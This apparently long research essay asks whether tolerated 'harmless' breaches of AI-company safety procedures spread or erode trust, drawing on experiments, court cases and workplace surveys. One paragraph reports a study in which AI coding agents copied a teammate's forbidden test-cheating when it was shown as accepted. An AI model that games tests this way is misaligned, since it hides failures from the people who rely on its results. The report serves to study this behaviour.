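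Between 55% and 70% of participants waited anyway. When the researchers asked people how they would act if various shares of other participants obeyed, about 20% said they would always follow the rule, 34% said they never would, and 31% said they would once enough others did.

In another round, the researchers showed participants how up to six others had behaved. Of those who saw nobody else, 77% followed the rule. In groups of two or more, seeing one person jump the light reduced this by about eight percentage points. When all six jumped it, 55% still waited. Seeing others obey made little difference. Participants then played again alone, and those who had seen more rule-breaking were still somewhat more likely to break the rule. Those who had seen everyone else break it were about 12 percentage points more likely to do so than those who had seen no one break it.

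A smaller follow-up with 490 new people suggests why. After watching others jump the light, participants considered jumping less inappropriate, but their approval of waiting did not fall. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also found that seeing violations led to more violations.

This study is the best evidence that breaches spread, and it fits this subject because the breaches in it did no harm. It also counts against the more alarming version of the claim, since most people kept obeying a pointless and expensive rule even when everyone around them broke it. Rules at an AI company usually have a purpose, which may make staff more willing to keep them. But a committee member who sees a respected chair skip a step may learn more from it than an online participant learns from a stranger's circle on a screen.

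The experiment did not test whether objecting to a breach stops it from spreading, because no participant saw anyone object. A breach kept secret would not spread by example, and publicizing one might even help it spread. In a separate experiment, where jumping the light also cancelled a donation to charity, Gächter and colleagues varied the punishment. A 10% chance of losing everything raised the rate of obedience only from 61% to 62%, while a 90% chance raised it to 78%. If this carries over, a company that reacts to one breach in ten may get little more obedience than one that never reacts.

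Street experiments have had mixed results. In *The spreading of disorder* (2008), Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg left flyers on parked bicycles in the Dutch city of Groningen. When the wall beside the bicycles was clean, 33% of the owners dropped the flyer on the ground, compared with 69% when the wall had graffiti. In another test, 13% of passers-by stole an envelope with a visible €5 note from a clean mailbox, and 27% did so when the mailbox had graffiti. These results went further than those of the traffic-light task, because a breach of one rule seemed to encourage people to break a different one.

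Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker criticised the methods and statistics of these studies. Marc Keuschnigg and Tobias Wolbring ran three field experiments in Germany and found that disorder spread, but only when little was at stake. A 2019 review by Daniel O'Brien, Chelsea Farrell and Brandon Welsh of the broader theory that run-down neighbourhoods make people behave worse found no consistent evidence that disorder makes residents more aggressive. If small violations spread more easily than serious ones, tolerating a late report might lead to more late reports without leading anyone to hide a failed test. This is a guess based on studies of littering and lost letters, and nobody has tested it in an office.

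One recent study varied whether a breach met with approval, but its subjects were AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave them programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one in the record still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat. The agents may have copied cheats partly because the record showed them how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which made even a rejected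 cheat useful. A committee member who hears about a skipped review doesn't learn anything similar, since everyone already knows how to skip a review. The study's percentages are not forecasts of what people on a safety board will do.

### What nobody has measured

No study follows a safety committee after it has tolerated a harmless breach. The experiments cover separate steps, such as forgiving a decision that turned out well or copying someone who jumps a light, and their participants had no shared history and no responsibility for anyone's safety. Committee members meet repeatedly, know why most of their rules exist, and may have to defend their conduct to a regulator. Those differences could make a breach spread less than it did online, but it could also spread more, because a habit that forms in a small group may last for years without an outsider seeing it.

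The recorded cases do not show whether tolerating one breach leads to others. Anthropic's training error recurred, but there is no sign that anyone had noticed the earlier instances and tolerated them. No one has published how many releases skipped the joint safety board's review after Microsoft's test in India.

A useful study would record each breach, whether anyone objected, and how often the same committee broke its rules afterwards. Anthropic's yearly outside review of its procedural commitments could supply some of this data if the reviewers counted breaches consistently. Committees that forgive breaches may already have been more careless, so a researcher would have to compare each committee with its own earlier record as well as with stricter committees.

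## Can anyone know that a breach made no difference?

It is much harder to tell which of a committee's breaches were harmless than to count them. Nobody can observe what the committee would have decided if it had followed its rules, so people can only infer it from votes, documents and the accounts of those involved. Judges have had a lot of practice at this, and they still disagree about particular cases.

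### Two American tests

American courts have two main tests for whether a federal agency's mistake mattered, which *The Not-So Harmless Error Rule* (Jurrens, 2021) calls outcome-based and record-based. Under the outcome-based test, a judge asks whether the agency would have decided differently without the mistake. Under the record-based test, the judge asks whether the mistake kept information or arguments out of the record, the material the agency had before it when it decided.

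The two tests can produce different results, as they did in a dispute over the endangered Delmarva fox squirrel. A developer wanted to build on the squirrel's habitat in Maryland and needed a permit from the US Fish and Wildlife Service. The Service had to publish the application and invite comments, but it left out a map of the land meant to make up for the lost habitat. It released the map too late for a conservation group to comment on it.

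In *Gerber v. Babbitt* (2001), the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the Service, holding that any such lapse "clearly had no bearing ... on the substance of the decision reached". An appeals court disagreed the next year. It found that the Service had broken the law by withholding critical information from public comment, according to a law reporter's summary, ELR's *Gerber v. Norton* (2002). Besides withholding the map, the Service had failed to make a legally required finding about limiting the harm to the squirrel.

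Jurrens explains that under the outcome-based test, the conservation group would probably have lost because it could not show that its comments would have changed the Service's decision. Hardly anyone can show that, because agencies have to consider comments but need not follow them. One court has said that an agency may adopt a rule "that all commentators think is stupid or unnecessary". Another court pointed out in 2010 that if only the outcome mattered, an agency could always skip the required process and say it would have adopted the same rule anyway.

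The record-based test is easier to apply, since a judge can check whether the map was in the file. But a breach that fails this test may not have changed the decision, because the missing document may have been irrelevant. Judges sometimes ask challengers what they would have added. In a case about a shortened comment period, the challengers lost because they could not name any argument that more time would have let them make.

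Jurrens found that in practice, judges since 2010 have most often just quoted the statute and then discussed the facts, without clearly using either test.

### "Highly likely" in the English courts

In three recent cases, a High Court judge found that a public authority had acted unlawfully but refused a remedy, because it was "highly likely" that the result would have been much the same anyway. The Court of Appeal agreed in one case and reversed the other two.

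It agreed in a case about a sheep farm in Wales. In March 2023 the planning committee of the Bannau Brycheiniog (Brecon Beacons) National Park allowed the farm to put roofs over two yards. Water from the area drains into the River Wye, a protected river already suffering from phosphate pollution, partly from manure. The law required the committee to consider an assessment of the effects on the river before giving permission, but the members voted without seeing the assessments, which existed only in draft. An officer approved the final versions later that day.

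The High Court judge called this "an entirely technical breach". The vote had been unanimous, the members knew that the environmental regulator supported the plan, and the objectors had found no new argument in the seven months since. The Court of Appeal, in *R (Bradbury) v Brecon Beacons National Park Authority* (2025), upheld the decision mainly by comparing documents. According to the finished assessments, the roofs would not harm the river if the permission carried certain conditions, such as a ban on housing livestock under them, all of which the committee had already imposed. The objectors said that they might have asked for a limit on sheep numbers or a study of the whole farm, but they could have done so without seeing the assessments.

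Lord Justice Lewis warned judges not to "predict" what an authority would have done. They should instead examine how the error affected the decision the authority actually made, and be slow to excuse the error if they can't tell. The distinction is fine, because any claim that the result would have been the same is a kind of prediction. He seems to mean that a judge may compare existing documents but should not imagine a debate that never took place.

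Documents written after a decision also need to be read with some care. The officer approved the assessments after the committee had voted, when an adverse conclusion would have been awkward. These assessments are convincing mainly because the 2021 and 2022 assessments and the draft from before the meeting had reached the same conclusions.

In the second case, a woman from St Lucia named Hippolyte applied in 2022 to settle in Britain under the Windrush Scheme, which helps long-settled Commonwealth migrants and their children. The Home Office refused because she had spent too much time abroad to meet the scheme's residence rule. The Home Secretary could make an exception, but officials treated Hippolyte's failure to meet the rule as a reason not to consider one. The High Court judge held that this was unlawful. But he thought the Home Secretary would very probably have refused an exception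 anyway, because Hippolyte had not suffered a historical injustice of the kind that led to the scheme.

In November 2025, the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *R (Hippolyte) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The Home Secretary had given no evidence of what she would have decided, so the judge had in effect decided for her. He had also not dealt with Hippolyte's main argument, that her ties to Britain brought her within the spirit of the scheme. The Home Office then produced a 2021 email in which an official saw no reason to do anything exceptional for her. The appeal judges doubted that they should admit it so late, and it did not persuade them. They accepted that the Home Secretary might well refuse her again. According to Jackson, in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, this was the first time an appeal court had overturned a refusal of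 relief under the test.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different* (2026) concludes that, in practice, only the decision-maker can provide the necessary evidence. Judges therefore rely on the party that gains most from a finding that the breach was harmless.

The third case arose when the London borough of Bromley decided in January 2025 to close the Poverest Centre, an adult education centre. The council had not consulted the 99 people with learning difficulties and disabilities who regularly used it. One of them, an autistic man with epilepsy who had attended four days a week for about 14 years, took the council to court. In *BUJ, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Bromley* (2026), a deputy High Court judge held that the council should have consulted them and that they had something relevant to say. But he was satisfied that nothing they said would have changed the result,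 because the council was short of money and land for housing, and its other centre was not suitable for homes.

In July 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the closure. Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley* (2026) explains that a consultation might have persuaded the council to keep some classes on the site next to the new housing. The council had already changed its plans by cutting a list of 20 surplus properties to 11, switching from selling the site to building affordable homes there, and reducing the number of homes from 50 to 44. The journal describes the same decision being made again as "possible, perhaps probable", which is less than highly likely. The judges did not accept that a failure to consult can never be harmless. Lord Justice Dingemans wrote that "everything depends on its particular facts", quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Lack of consultation sees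 Court of Appeal quash decision by council* (2026).

In two of the three appeals, a judge who had heard both sides and had no stake in the answer felt sure of a result that three other judges considered uncertain. These appeals are not a fair sample, because people tend to appeal doubtful cases.

Making an authority decide again does not settle what it would have done the first time, either. If Bromley consults the users and then closes the centre, this may be because their views would never have changed the decision, or because the council had become attached to a plan it had pursued for 18 months.

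### Recounting a vote without the conflicted members

A vote seems to offer firmer evidence, because anyone can subtract the votes of members who should not have taken part. Lurie and colleagues did this in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006) for the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. At 73% of the 221 meetings they studied from 2001 to 2004, at least one committee member or voting consultant had declared a financial conflict of interest, such as consulting fees or shares. Only 76 meetings included a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug.

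Removing everyone with a conflict of interest made the voting margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, by a median of three votes and at most eight. The margin became more favourable at eight meetings and stayed the same at four, and the outcome did not change at any meeting.

These figures make the conflicts look more influential than they may have been. Up to half of the votes were unanimously in favour of the drug, and removing anybody from a unanimous vote shrinks the margin, whether or not money influenced that person's vote. Comparing members with their colleagues at the same meeting is a better way to look for bias. In that comparison, members with any conflict were about 10% more likely to support the drug, which Lurie and colleagues called a weak association.

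A recount can also change the result. The same paper describes a 2005 meeting, outside the study period, about the safety of three anti-inflammatory drugs. Without the votes of members who had conflicts of interest, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market.

The type of conflict also seems to matter. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, members with financial ties only to the drug's sponsor tended to vote in its favour, while those with ties to several companies did not.

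Suppose a nine-member safety board approves a model by seven votes to two, and two of the seven turn out to own shares in the company. Removing their votes still leaves a majority of five to two, but this recount doesn't account for anything they did besides voting. They may have asked the questions that framed the discussion, or reassured a colleague who was having doubts.

| Example 1 (invented numbers) | For | Against | Result |
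|---|---|---|---|
| The actual vote | 7 | 2 | Approved |
| Without the two shareholders | 5 | 2 | Approved |
| With two replacements who both vote no | 5 | 4 | Approved |
| Without the shareholders or their influence on two colleagues | 3 | 4 | Rejected |

The release would still have had enough votes even if both replacements had opposed it. But if the shareholders persuaded just two colleagues to vote yes, the board would have rejected the model had the shareholders not taken part. The minutes may not show who persuaded whom, and the colleagues may not know themselves.

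Lurie and colleagues recognised this problem and checked whether committees with a larger share of conflicted members were more likely to favour the drug. They found no such pattern, but they had few meetings to work with and could not allow for other influences, such as a forceful chair. Members had also declared the conflicts studied, usually in a statement read aloud at the start of the meeting, so other members could take them into account, which they could not do with a shareholding they didn't know about.

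American criminal courts do not try to work out whether some errors changed the verdict. Jurrens notes that a biased judge is among the few defects that always count as harmful, however strong the evidence against the defendant. This rule will sometimes undo a correct result, but it means nobody has to guess how the bias affected the verdict.

### Excusing many breaches one at a time

Judging a breach harmless can seem safe in a single case but be unsafe when repeated across many. Suppose a reviewer looks at 20 separate breaches and is 90% confident that each was harmless. If that confidence is justified and the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that all 20 were harmless is 0.9^20, or about 12%, which leaves about an 88% chance that at least one changed a result.

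| Example 2 (invented numbers): confidence that each breach was harmless | Chance that at least one of 20 changed a result | Average number that changed a result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 2 |
| 95% | 64% | 1 |
| 99% | 18% | 0.2 |

The errors may well be correlated. A reviewer who misunderstands one kind of test will misjudge every breach that involves it. In the extreme case, where the reviewer is either right about all 20 breaches or wrong about all 20, the chance that any result changed falls to 10%, but if one changed, all 20 did, so the average number of changed results is still two.

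A company could therefore have a sensible reason for excusing each breach and still have released a model that it would otherwise have held back. The calculation cannot show which model that was, but it suggests requiring more confidence that a breach made no difference when breaches are common than when they are rare. That is hard for anyone who sees only one case at a time.

The English test does not provide a figure for this calculation. A lower court had placed "highly likely" between the civil and criminal standards of proof, but in *Bradbury* the Court of Appeal doubted that this was correct or helpful.

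### Why AI companies are harder to check

An AI company that breaks its own rule usually also judges the effect of the breach, as Anthropic did when it called the risk from its late tests minimal. The company may be right, and its staff know the model best. But when it publishes that judgment on its website, it does not have to meet the standard that applies to English public authorities making the same argument. Those authorities have a duty to be candid with the court. In *Hippolyte* the Court of Appeal repeated that they should explain fully and accurately in a witness statement how they reached their decision, rather than leave their lawyers to argue the point.

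The evidence may also not exist. The Welsh planning committee's assessments were finished late, but the judges could still compare them with the decision. A company that finishes a safety review a week after releasing a model is in a similar position, especially if it kept the earlier drafts. If it skipped the review, there is nothing to compare, which is closer to Hippolyte's case, where officials never considered the question.

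Unlike planning committees, AI companies can keep an exact copy of a model and run the missing test on it later. If the testers use the methods available when the test was due, this should give a fair idea of what the result would have been, but it can't show how the board would have interpreted it. Testers who know that the model has been in use for months without trouble may also read a borderline score too generously. Using testers who don't know which model they are testing would help, though that may be difficult with a well-known model.

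Some harms take a long time to appear. Suppose a board skips a security review in March, and in April the company declares the breach harmless because nothing has gone wrong. In September an outsider finds a serious flaw of the kind the review would have looked for. The flaw was there all along, and a month without incident was poor evidence that the review would have found nothing. Any finding that a skipped review was harmless should therefore stay open to correction, at least while the model is in use.

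Outside reviewers of an AI company would do better to start by asking which documents the board should have had and which it did have. They can answer this from the record, without guessing what board members would have thought. If a document was missing, the company can then try to show that its absence did not matter.

### Breaches that plainly changed nothing

People can sometimes know that a breach made no difference. Suppose a committee makes its decision and then files its report with a regulator one day late. The delay cannot have affected the decision, which had already been made. This is clear without working out what would have happened if the report had been on time, and an investigation would waste time. The calculation about repeated judgements also gives little reason for doubt here. With 99.99% confidence in each case, the chance that any of 20 such breaches changed a result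 is about 0.2%.

This reply is right, but it covers fewer breaches than it may seem to, because someone outside the committee may have been waiting for the report. If a regulator would have used that day to ask for a delay, the late filing could have changed the regulator's decision, even though it came too late to change the committee's. In *Bradbury*, the Court of Appeal contrasted the sheep farm with an earlier dispute about wind turbines, in which a council published a 74-page technical report on noise the day before its meeting. An objector had no time to respond or to have his own expert look at it.

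## Do breaches lower trust when the result is acceptable?

Suppose an AI company skips a required test, and outside reviewers later run it and get a result that would have led to the same decision. Even if everyone agrees that the breach was harmless, some people may trust the company less because they have learned that it skips tests. Psychologists have studied reactions to fair and unfair procedures for about fifty years, but they have focused mostly on people who did not get what they wanted.

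Research on procedural justice is best known for the fair process effect, in which people accept a bad result more readily when they think the process was fair. For example, a driver who loses an appeal against a fine will usually take it better if the judge listened. Harmless breaches raise nearly the reverse question of whether an unfair process lowers trust in a body when the result is acceptable. The fair process effect doesn't settle this, because it might hold for people who lose even if people who win hardly notice how the body decided.

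It also matters who finds the result acceptable. If a board skips a review and approves a release that it would have approved anyway, the result is good for an employee who wanted the release but bad for a colleague who argued for delay. The breach didn't change the result for either of them, but the research suggests that they may react to it quite differently.

### How process and result combine

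Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 independent samples. They found that a fair process affected people's reactions more when the result was bad, and that a good result affected their reactions more when the process was unfair.

| | Fair process | Unfair process |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | Favourable reaction | Slightly less favourable |
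| Bad result | Fairly favourable | By far the least favourable |

According to *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations* (Brockner, Heuer and colleagues, 2002), an employee who misses a promotion after an unfair process blames the manager. After a fair process, the employee finds it harder to blame the manager and may think less of themselves instead. By the same reasoning, an unfair process may bother an employee less if they get the promotion, because they have no loss to blame on anyone.

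If AI companies fit this pattern, skipping a review would lower trust in the company only a little among people who like the release, and much more among those who opposed it. Safety staff often argue for caution, so a harmless breach may damage their trust the most.

### Trusted and distrusted companies

Whether this pattern holds depends on how much people already trusted the decision-maker, according to three studies in *Trust in decision-making authorities dictates the form of the interactive relationship* (Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues, 2015). People with high trust reacted especially badly when both the process and the result were bad, as in the table. People with low trust reacted especially well when both were good, and otherwise stayed fairly negative. The researchers think that people interpret a decision to fit what they already expect, and change their minds only when the evidence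 clearly contradicts those expectations.

This leads to different predictions for trusted and distrusted AI companies. A trusted company that breaks a rule but makes a good decision should lose little trust, because the good decision is enough to preserve its reputation. It should lose far more if the decision is also bad. A distrusted company has less trust to lose, but a breach would prevent a good decision from improving its reputation, as it otherwise might have. If the decision is bad, the breach should make little further difference, since people expected no better.

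The manuscript version of *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities* includes an experiment that comes close to testing a breach with a good result. 247 adults imagined applying for a job they wanted, with a human resources manager making the decision. The selection process had nine parts, including intelligence tests, personality tests and interviews. The researchers randomly varied whether the manager had a good or bad reputation, whether the applicant got the job, and whether the manager based the decision on all nine parts or only one. Participants then rated the manager's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

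| What the applicant learned | Manager with a good reputation | Manager with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer, all nine parts used | 6.18 | 4.11 |
| Job offer, one part used | 5.04 | 2.82 |
| No offer, all nine parts used | 5.38 | 2.75 |
| No offer, one part used | 3.62 | 2.43 |

Even among applicants who got the job, ignoring most of the selection process lowered the trusted manager's rating by 1.14 points and the distrusted manager's by 1.29. Among rejected applicants, it lowered the trusted manager's rating by 1.76 points, so the good result did reduce the damage, but by much less than the theory suggests. The distrusted manager's ratings fit the prediction better. Among rejected applicants, ignoring the process lowered them by only 0.32 points, because these applicants thought badly of that manager whether or not the process was followed.

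This is the best evidence here that an unfair process can reduce trust among people who like the result. But the applicants knew the manager only from a short description, so one new fact could easily change their opinion. They also couldn't be sure that the full process would have produced the same offer, so some may have rated the manager lower for risking a wrong decision rather than for breaking a procedure that turned out not to matter.

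The manuscript also reports four workplace surveys from the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, and prior trust made a similar difference in all of them. Two of the surveys recorded how long people had been in their jobs, and in both the effect was strong among newer employees and too weak to detect among long-serving ones. An experienced committee member may therefore react less to a single breach than a new member who is still learning what the company is like.

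In the manuscript's five studies, the pattern from the 1996 review appeared only among participants with high trust, not in any full sample. The researchers speculate that people had become less trusting of managers since the earlier studies. If so, it would be risky to assume that a good result will protect an AI company whose staff or critics are already suspicious.

### The same result from a different process

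Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, isolated the effect of a process by keeping the result the same, using lotteries in bargaining games where players could reject a proposed division of money. They found that players treated an unbiased lottery much like an equal split, even though the lottery would leave one of them with less. Players were also more willing to accept an unequal division when it came from an unbiased lottery than from a biased one.

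These players had money at stake, which makes their choices more convincing than answers about an imaginary job. However, the unequal division was a bad result for the person deciding whether to accept it, so the experiment shows that people resent losing a rigged draw but doesn't test whether they would object to winning one. It also measured only whether players accepted a division, which is different from whether they trusted whoever ran the lottery.

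A Dutch experiment in 2019 measured trust directly. Researchers asked 239 people with a non-Western background at two shopping centres in Utrecht to imagine standing trial for insulting their neighbours. They chose this group because some of its members feel that Dutch society judges them negatively. In one version the judge listened patiently and asked questions. In the other he interrupted and seemed to have made up his mind. Both trials ended with a €400 fine.

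Trust in Dutch judges averaged 4.91 out of 7 after the fair hearing and 4.42 after the unfair one, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Participants rated Dutch judges in general, so imagining an encounter with one judge seems to have affected their view of the whole profession. But the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded six people whose answers had an unusually large influence on the result.

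Participants also thought the same €400 fine was less fair after the unfair hearing. This makes it harder to hold the result fixed, because people may think less of an identical result if it comes from a bad process. A company that says a breach "changed nothing" may be right about its decision, but people may still like the decision less.

In both the lotteries and the Dutch trial, people disliked the result. Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, also studied people who liked the result. In the first of two American experiments, 861 people watched a video of a police chase that ended with an officer running a driver off the road, then read a news story about a court ruling on the chase. In the second, 1,785 people watched a video of an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic and read about a ruling on whether police could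 shut it down.

The researchers varied who won and how the court explained itself. The court either gave an even-handed opinion, calling the case difficult and conceding that the losing side had made a good point, or a one-sided opinion, calling the answer obvious and dismissing the loser's argument. Agreeing with the ruling raised ratings of the court's fairness by 20% in the first experiment and 33% in the second, while even-handed reasoning raised them by only 5% and 3%. The reasoning had no detectable effect on the legitimacy of courts, which the researchers measured with questions such as whether courts can generally be trusted to do the right thing.

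Differences between the two studies could explain why this result seems to contradict the job experiment. The job applicants learned that the employer had ignored eight of the nine parts of its process, while the readers saw only a difference in tone. A court can follow every rule and still write a dismissive opinion. Many readers also did not notice the difference, since participants in the first experiment got about a third of the questions about the court's reasoning wrong. Among people who answered such questions correctly, the reasoning had a larger effect on perceived fairness but still none on legitimacy.

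The issues were also deeply divisive, and none of the readers was a party to the case. In those respects, the readers resemble members of the public reading about an AI company's safety board. The job applicants are more like employees, whom the company's decisions affect directly. A harmless breach may therefore damage employees' trust without much effect on the company's public reputation.

### Evidence from a Dutch court

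Surveys of people with real cases are less artificial than these experiments. In 2015, researchers questioned 483 people at a district court in the central Netherlands, before and after their hearings. The cases concerned traffic fines, minor crimes and disputes with public authorities, mostly over benefits. People who thought their hearing was fairer trusted the judge much more.

Of these people, 241 had heard the result and answered the questions about it. Each extra point of perceived fairness on a seven-point scale went with 0.75 points more trust in the judge among those with a relatively bad result, and 0.51 points more among those with a relatively good one. The process therefore seemed to matter even when the result was relatively good, though about a third less.

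The difference came mainly from traffic cases, where the figures were 0.80 after a bad result and only 0.20 after a good one. In criminal cases, the researchers found no clear difference. They were unsure why, but criminal defendants did say they had more at stake. If higher stakes explain the lack of a clear difference, a good result may do little to protect an AI company that breaks its rules on a major release.

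Such a survey cannot show that the fairer hearings caused the trust. People who already trust judges may see the same hearing as fairer, and the questions about fairness included whether the judge was competent and professional, which is close to asking about trust. A smaller group in the disputes with public authorities rated their hearings before and after learning the result. Their average rating fell from 5.81 to 5.45, so opinions of a process evidently depend partly on its outcome.

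### When the result matters far more

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) provides the strongest evidence that improving a process achieves little. It reports 27 experiments in Sweden, 18 with written scenarios and nine in classrooms. Most participants were high-school students, but the scenarios also went to teachers, university students and travellers at Gothenburg's main station. In a typical scenario, a municipality decided whether to ban religious symbols in schools, either by referendum or by letting experts choose.

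In the classroom experiments, researchers gave each class real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. They chose at random how each class would decide, for example by a direct vote or through representatives. Afterwards, the students rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

In all 27 experiments, getting the preferred result increased acceptance more than the supposedly better process did, usually at least twice as much. The researchers then surveyed 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited national panel about a proposed local ban on begging, a prominent political issue at the time. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.416 on the researchers' scale, while deciding by referendum instead of in the local council raised it by 0.024, too little to distinguish from no effect.

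The researchers also explain why procedures might appear to matter more in other studies. Among the travellers in Gothenburg, a referendum raised the perceived fairness of the process by 0.285, and each unit of perceived fairness was associated with a 0.378 increase in acceptance. The effect of a referendum on acceptance through perceived fairness was therefore about 0.108 (0.285 × 0.378). Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.397, of which 0.323 was direct and 0.074 came from making the process seem fairer.

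A researcher who measures only the link between perceived fairness and acceptance will therefore find a strong relationship, even if changing the actual process would raise acceptance much less. This is a serious problem for the Dutch court survey, which measured how fair people thought their hearings were but did not change the hearings. The problem is smaller for the job experiment, which varied the process at random.

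Most of the Swedish experiments compared procedures that are all legitimate. Someone may prefer a referendum without thinking that a council breaks any rule by deciding for itself. One classroom experiment came closer to a breach, because in some classes the organisers interfered on behalf of the losing option after the vote and made the students vote again. Students' acceptance was 0.135 higher without this interference and 0.249 higher when they got the result they preferred.

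That was the largest effect of process in any of the nine classroom experiments, and the closest process came to matching the effect of the result in all 27 experiments. It suggests that people care more about interference with a vote than about which legitimate procedure a body uses. But this was one experiment with 210 students, and the largest of many results is often partly luck. The breach was also not harmless, because a forced second vote can change the result.

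### Accepting a decision and trusting the body

Esaiasson and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a particular decision, but allow that fair procedures may still build trust in an authority over time. Acceptance differs from trust because people may accept a decision they like, or one that would be pointless to fight, without trusting the body that made it. Trust also concerns decisions that the body has not made yet. A board's habit of skipping reviews may be a better guide to those decisions than the fact that its last release went well.

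The job experiment offers some support for this. Participants rated both their attraction to the employer and the manager's trustworthiness. Averaged across the groups, a job offer raised attraction by about 1.6 points, and using the full selection process raised it by about 1.0. The offer raised trustworthiness ratings by about 1.0 points and the full process by about 1.1. The result therefore affected attraction to the employer more than the process did, while the two affected trust in the manager about equally.

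In the American experiments with court opinions, by contrast, the reasoning slightly affected how fair people thought a ruling was but not their general view of courts. That may be because most adults have had years to form an opinion of courts, and one news story is unlikely to change it. Few people have any opinion of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so a report that someone had bypassed it could affect trust in it more, though nobody has tested this.

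The Swedish results make it likely that most people who like a release will still accept it after learning that the company skipped a step. But the results do not rule out a loss of trust after a harmless breach, so a company could easily mistake this acceptance for evidence that the breach did not damage its reputation.

### How closely this fits a harmless breach

These experiments varied whether a judge listened, whether a lottery was biased or how much information an employer used. None told participants that a body had broken a published rule and that the result would have been the same without the breach. A procedure can seem unfair even if it breaks no rule, and a breach may seem fair, as when a board waives a pointless form for everyone.

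The evidence is most relevant to a skipped review and least relevant to a missed deadline. An employer who ignores eight parts of a nine-part process resembles a board that approves a model without reading the security assessment. None of the evidence resembles Anthropic's three-day overrun, so the fall of more than a point in the job experiment is not a good estimate of the effect of a late test.

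The participants were mostly students, members of the public and people with court cases. Experts may forgive a company for skipping a test they know was unlikely to find anything, or react more strongly than a layperson would if they realise the test was the only check on a particular danger.

In most of these experiments, participants also learned about the process and the result together, from a neutral description. News of a breach at an AI company seldom comes from a neutral source, and who reports it could affect trust as much as the breach itself does.

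### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would vary the breach, the result and how the news came out, choosing each independently and at random. Participants could read about a fictional AI company whose published rules require a security review before its board decides on a release.

| What varies | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | The board reads the required review | The board decides without it |
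| Result | The board approves the release | The board delays the release |
| Source of the news | The company's own report | A journalist's investigation |

Participants would say whether they favoured the release before reading the story, so that the researchers could tell who got the result they wanted. In the versions with a breach, outside reviewers would later carry out the missing review and support the board's decision, to make it as clear as possible that the breach did no harm. In the versions without a breach, the company or the journalist would report that the board had followed its rules, so that the source of the news varied in both sets of versions.

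Participants would rate the company's competence and honesty separately, because a breach could affect the two differently. They would also say whether they would rely on the company's word about something nobody could check and, separately, whether they accepted the decision. The researchers should repeat these questions a few weeks later, since a drop in trust immediately after reading a story may not last. They could add a version in which the board gets the review three days late, to test whether people distinguish a missed deadline from a skipped review.

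The three features produce eight groups. If a breach lowered trust by a third of a standard deviation, as the unfair hearing did in the Dutch trial experiment, about 145 people per group, or about 1,160 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between any two groups. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people, or about 4,600.

An online panel could supply that many members of the public, but AI companies do not have that many safety staff. Each employee could instead read several stories about different fictional companies, because comparing each person's own answers takes fewer people than comparing separate groups. Outside safety researchers could do the same. The employees should answer anonymously and to someone outside their company, or they may hesitate to say they would distrust an employer much like their own.

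If the skipped review lowered trust even among people who favoured the board's decision, and did so regardless of who revealed it, that would be good evidence that a breach itself does damage even when the result is acceptable. If trust fell only when a journalist broke the story, the damage would come mainly from the appearance of concealment, and a company could avoid much of it by reporting the breach first.

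## Does lost trust make people follow rules less?

Employees may stop trusting a company that breaks its own rules but still follow those rules themselves. An engineer who believes the safety board is a sham may still send it every test result on time, because her job depends on it. Tyler's theory predicts that people who stop seeing an authority as legitimate will obey it less. If that is wrong, a harmless breach may lose a company some goodwill without making its models less safe.

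Most of the research measures legitimacy rather than trust. The two often go together, but someone can doubt that a board is honest and still think it has the right to decide.

### Surveys of employees

In an article for NYU Stern, the business school where Steven Blader taught management, he and Tyler describe using two surveys to test two explanations of why employees follow rules. The first explanation is that supervisors watch employees and can punish or reward them. The second is that employees think their managers have a right to set the rules, or feel that the company shares their moral values.

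The first study surveyed 540 employees in one division of a multinational bank, who had worked there for 13 years on average. On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very often), they rated how often they followed their supervisor's policies, how often they followed policies when nobody would know, and how often they neglected the rules. Legitimacy and shared values predicted all three ratings better than monitoring and sanctions did.

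According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*, the second survey covered 4,430 employees from organisations across the United States, and 831 supervisors rated their employees' behaviour. In the employees' own answers, legitimacy and shared values again predicted who broke rules and who followed them unobserved better than monitoring and sanctions did. But monitoring and sanctions better predicted ordinary compliance.

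That exception matters for AI companies because a safety board can easily see whether a team met a deadline, but not how hard the team tried to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. If the second survey is right, staff who lose respect for the board may still submit reports on time because they are supervised, but do worse work where nobody checks.

The wording of the questions may explain some of these results. Blader and Tyler measured legitimacy partly by asking whether people agreed that "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". Anyone who agrees with that will probably also say they rarely disobey. The supervisors' ratings guard against employees overstating how well they follow rules, but supervisors cannot rate what employees do when nobody is watching.

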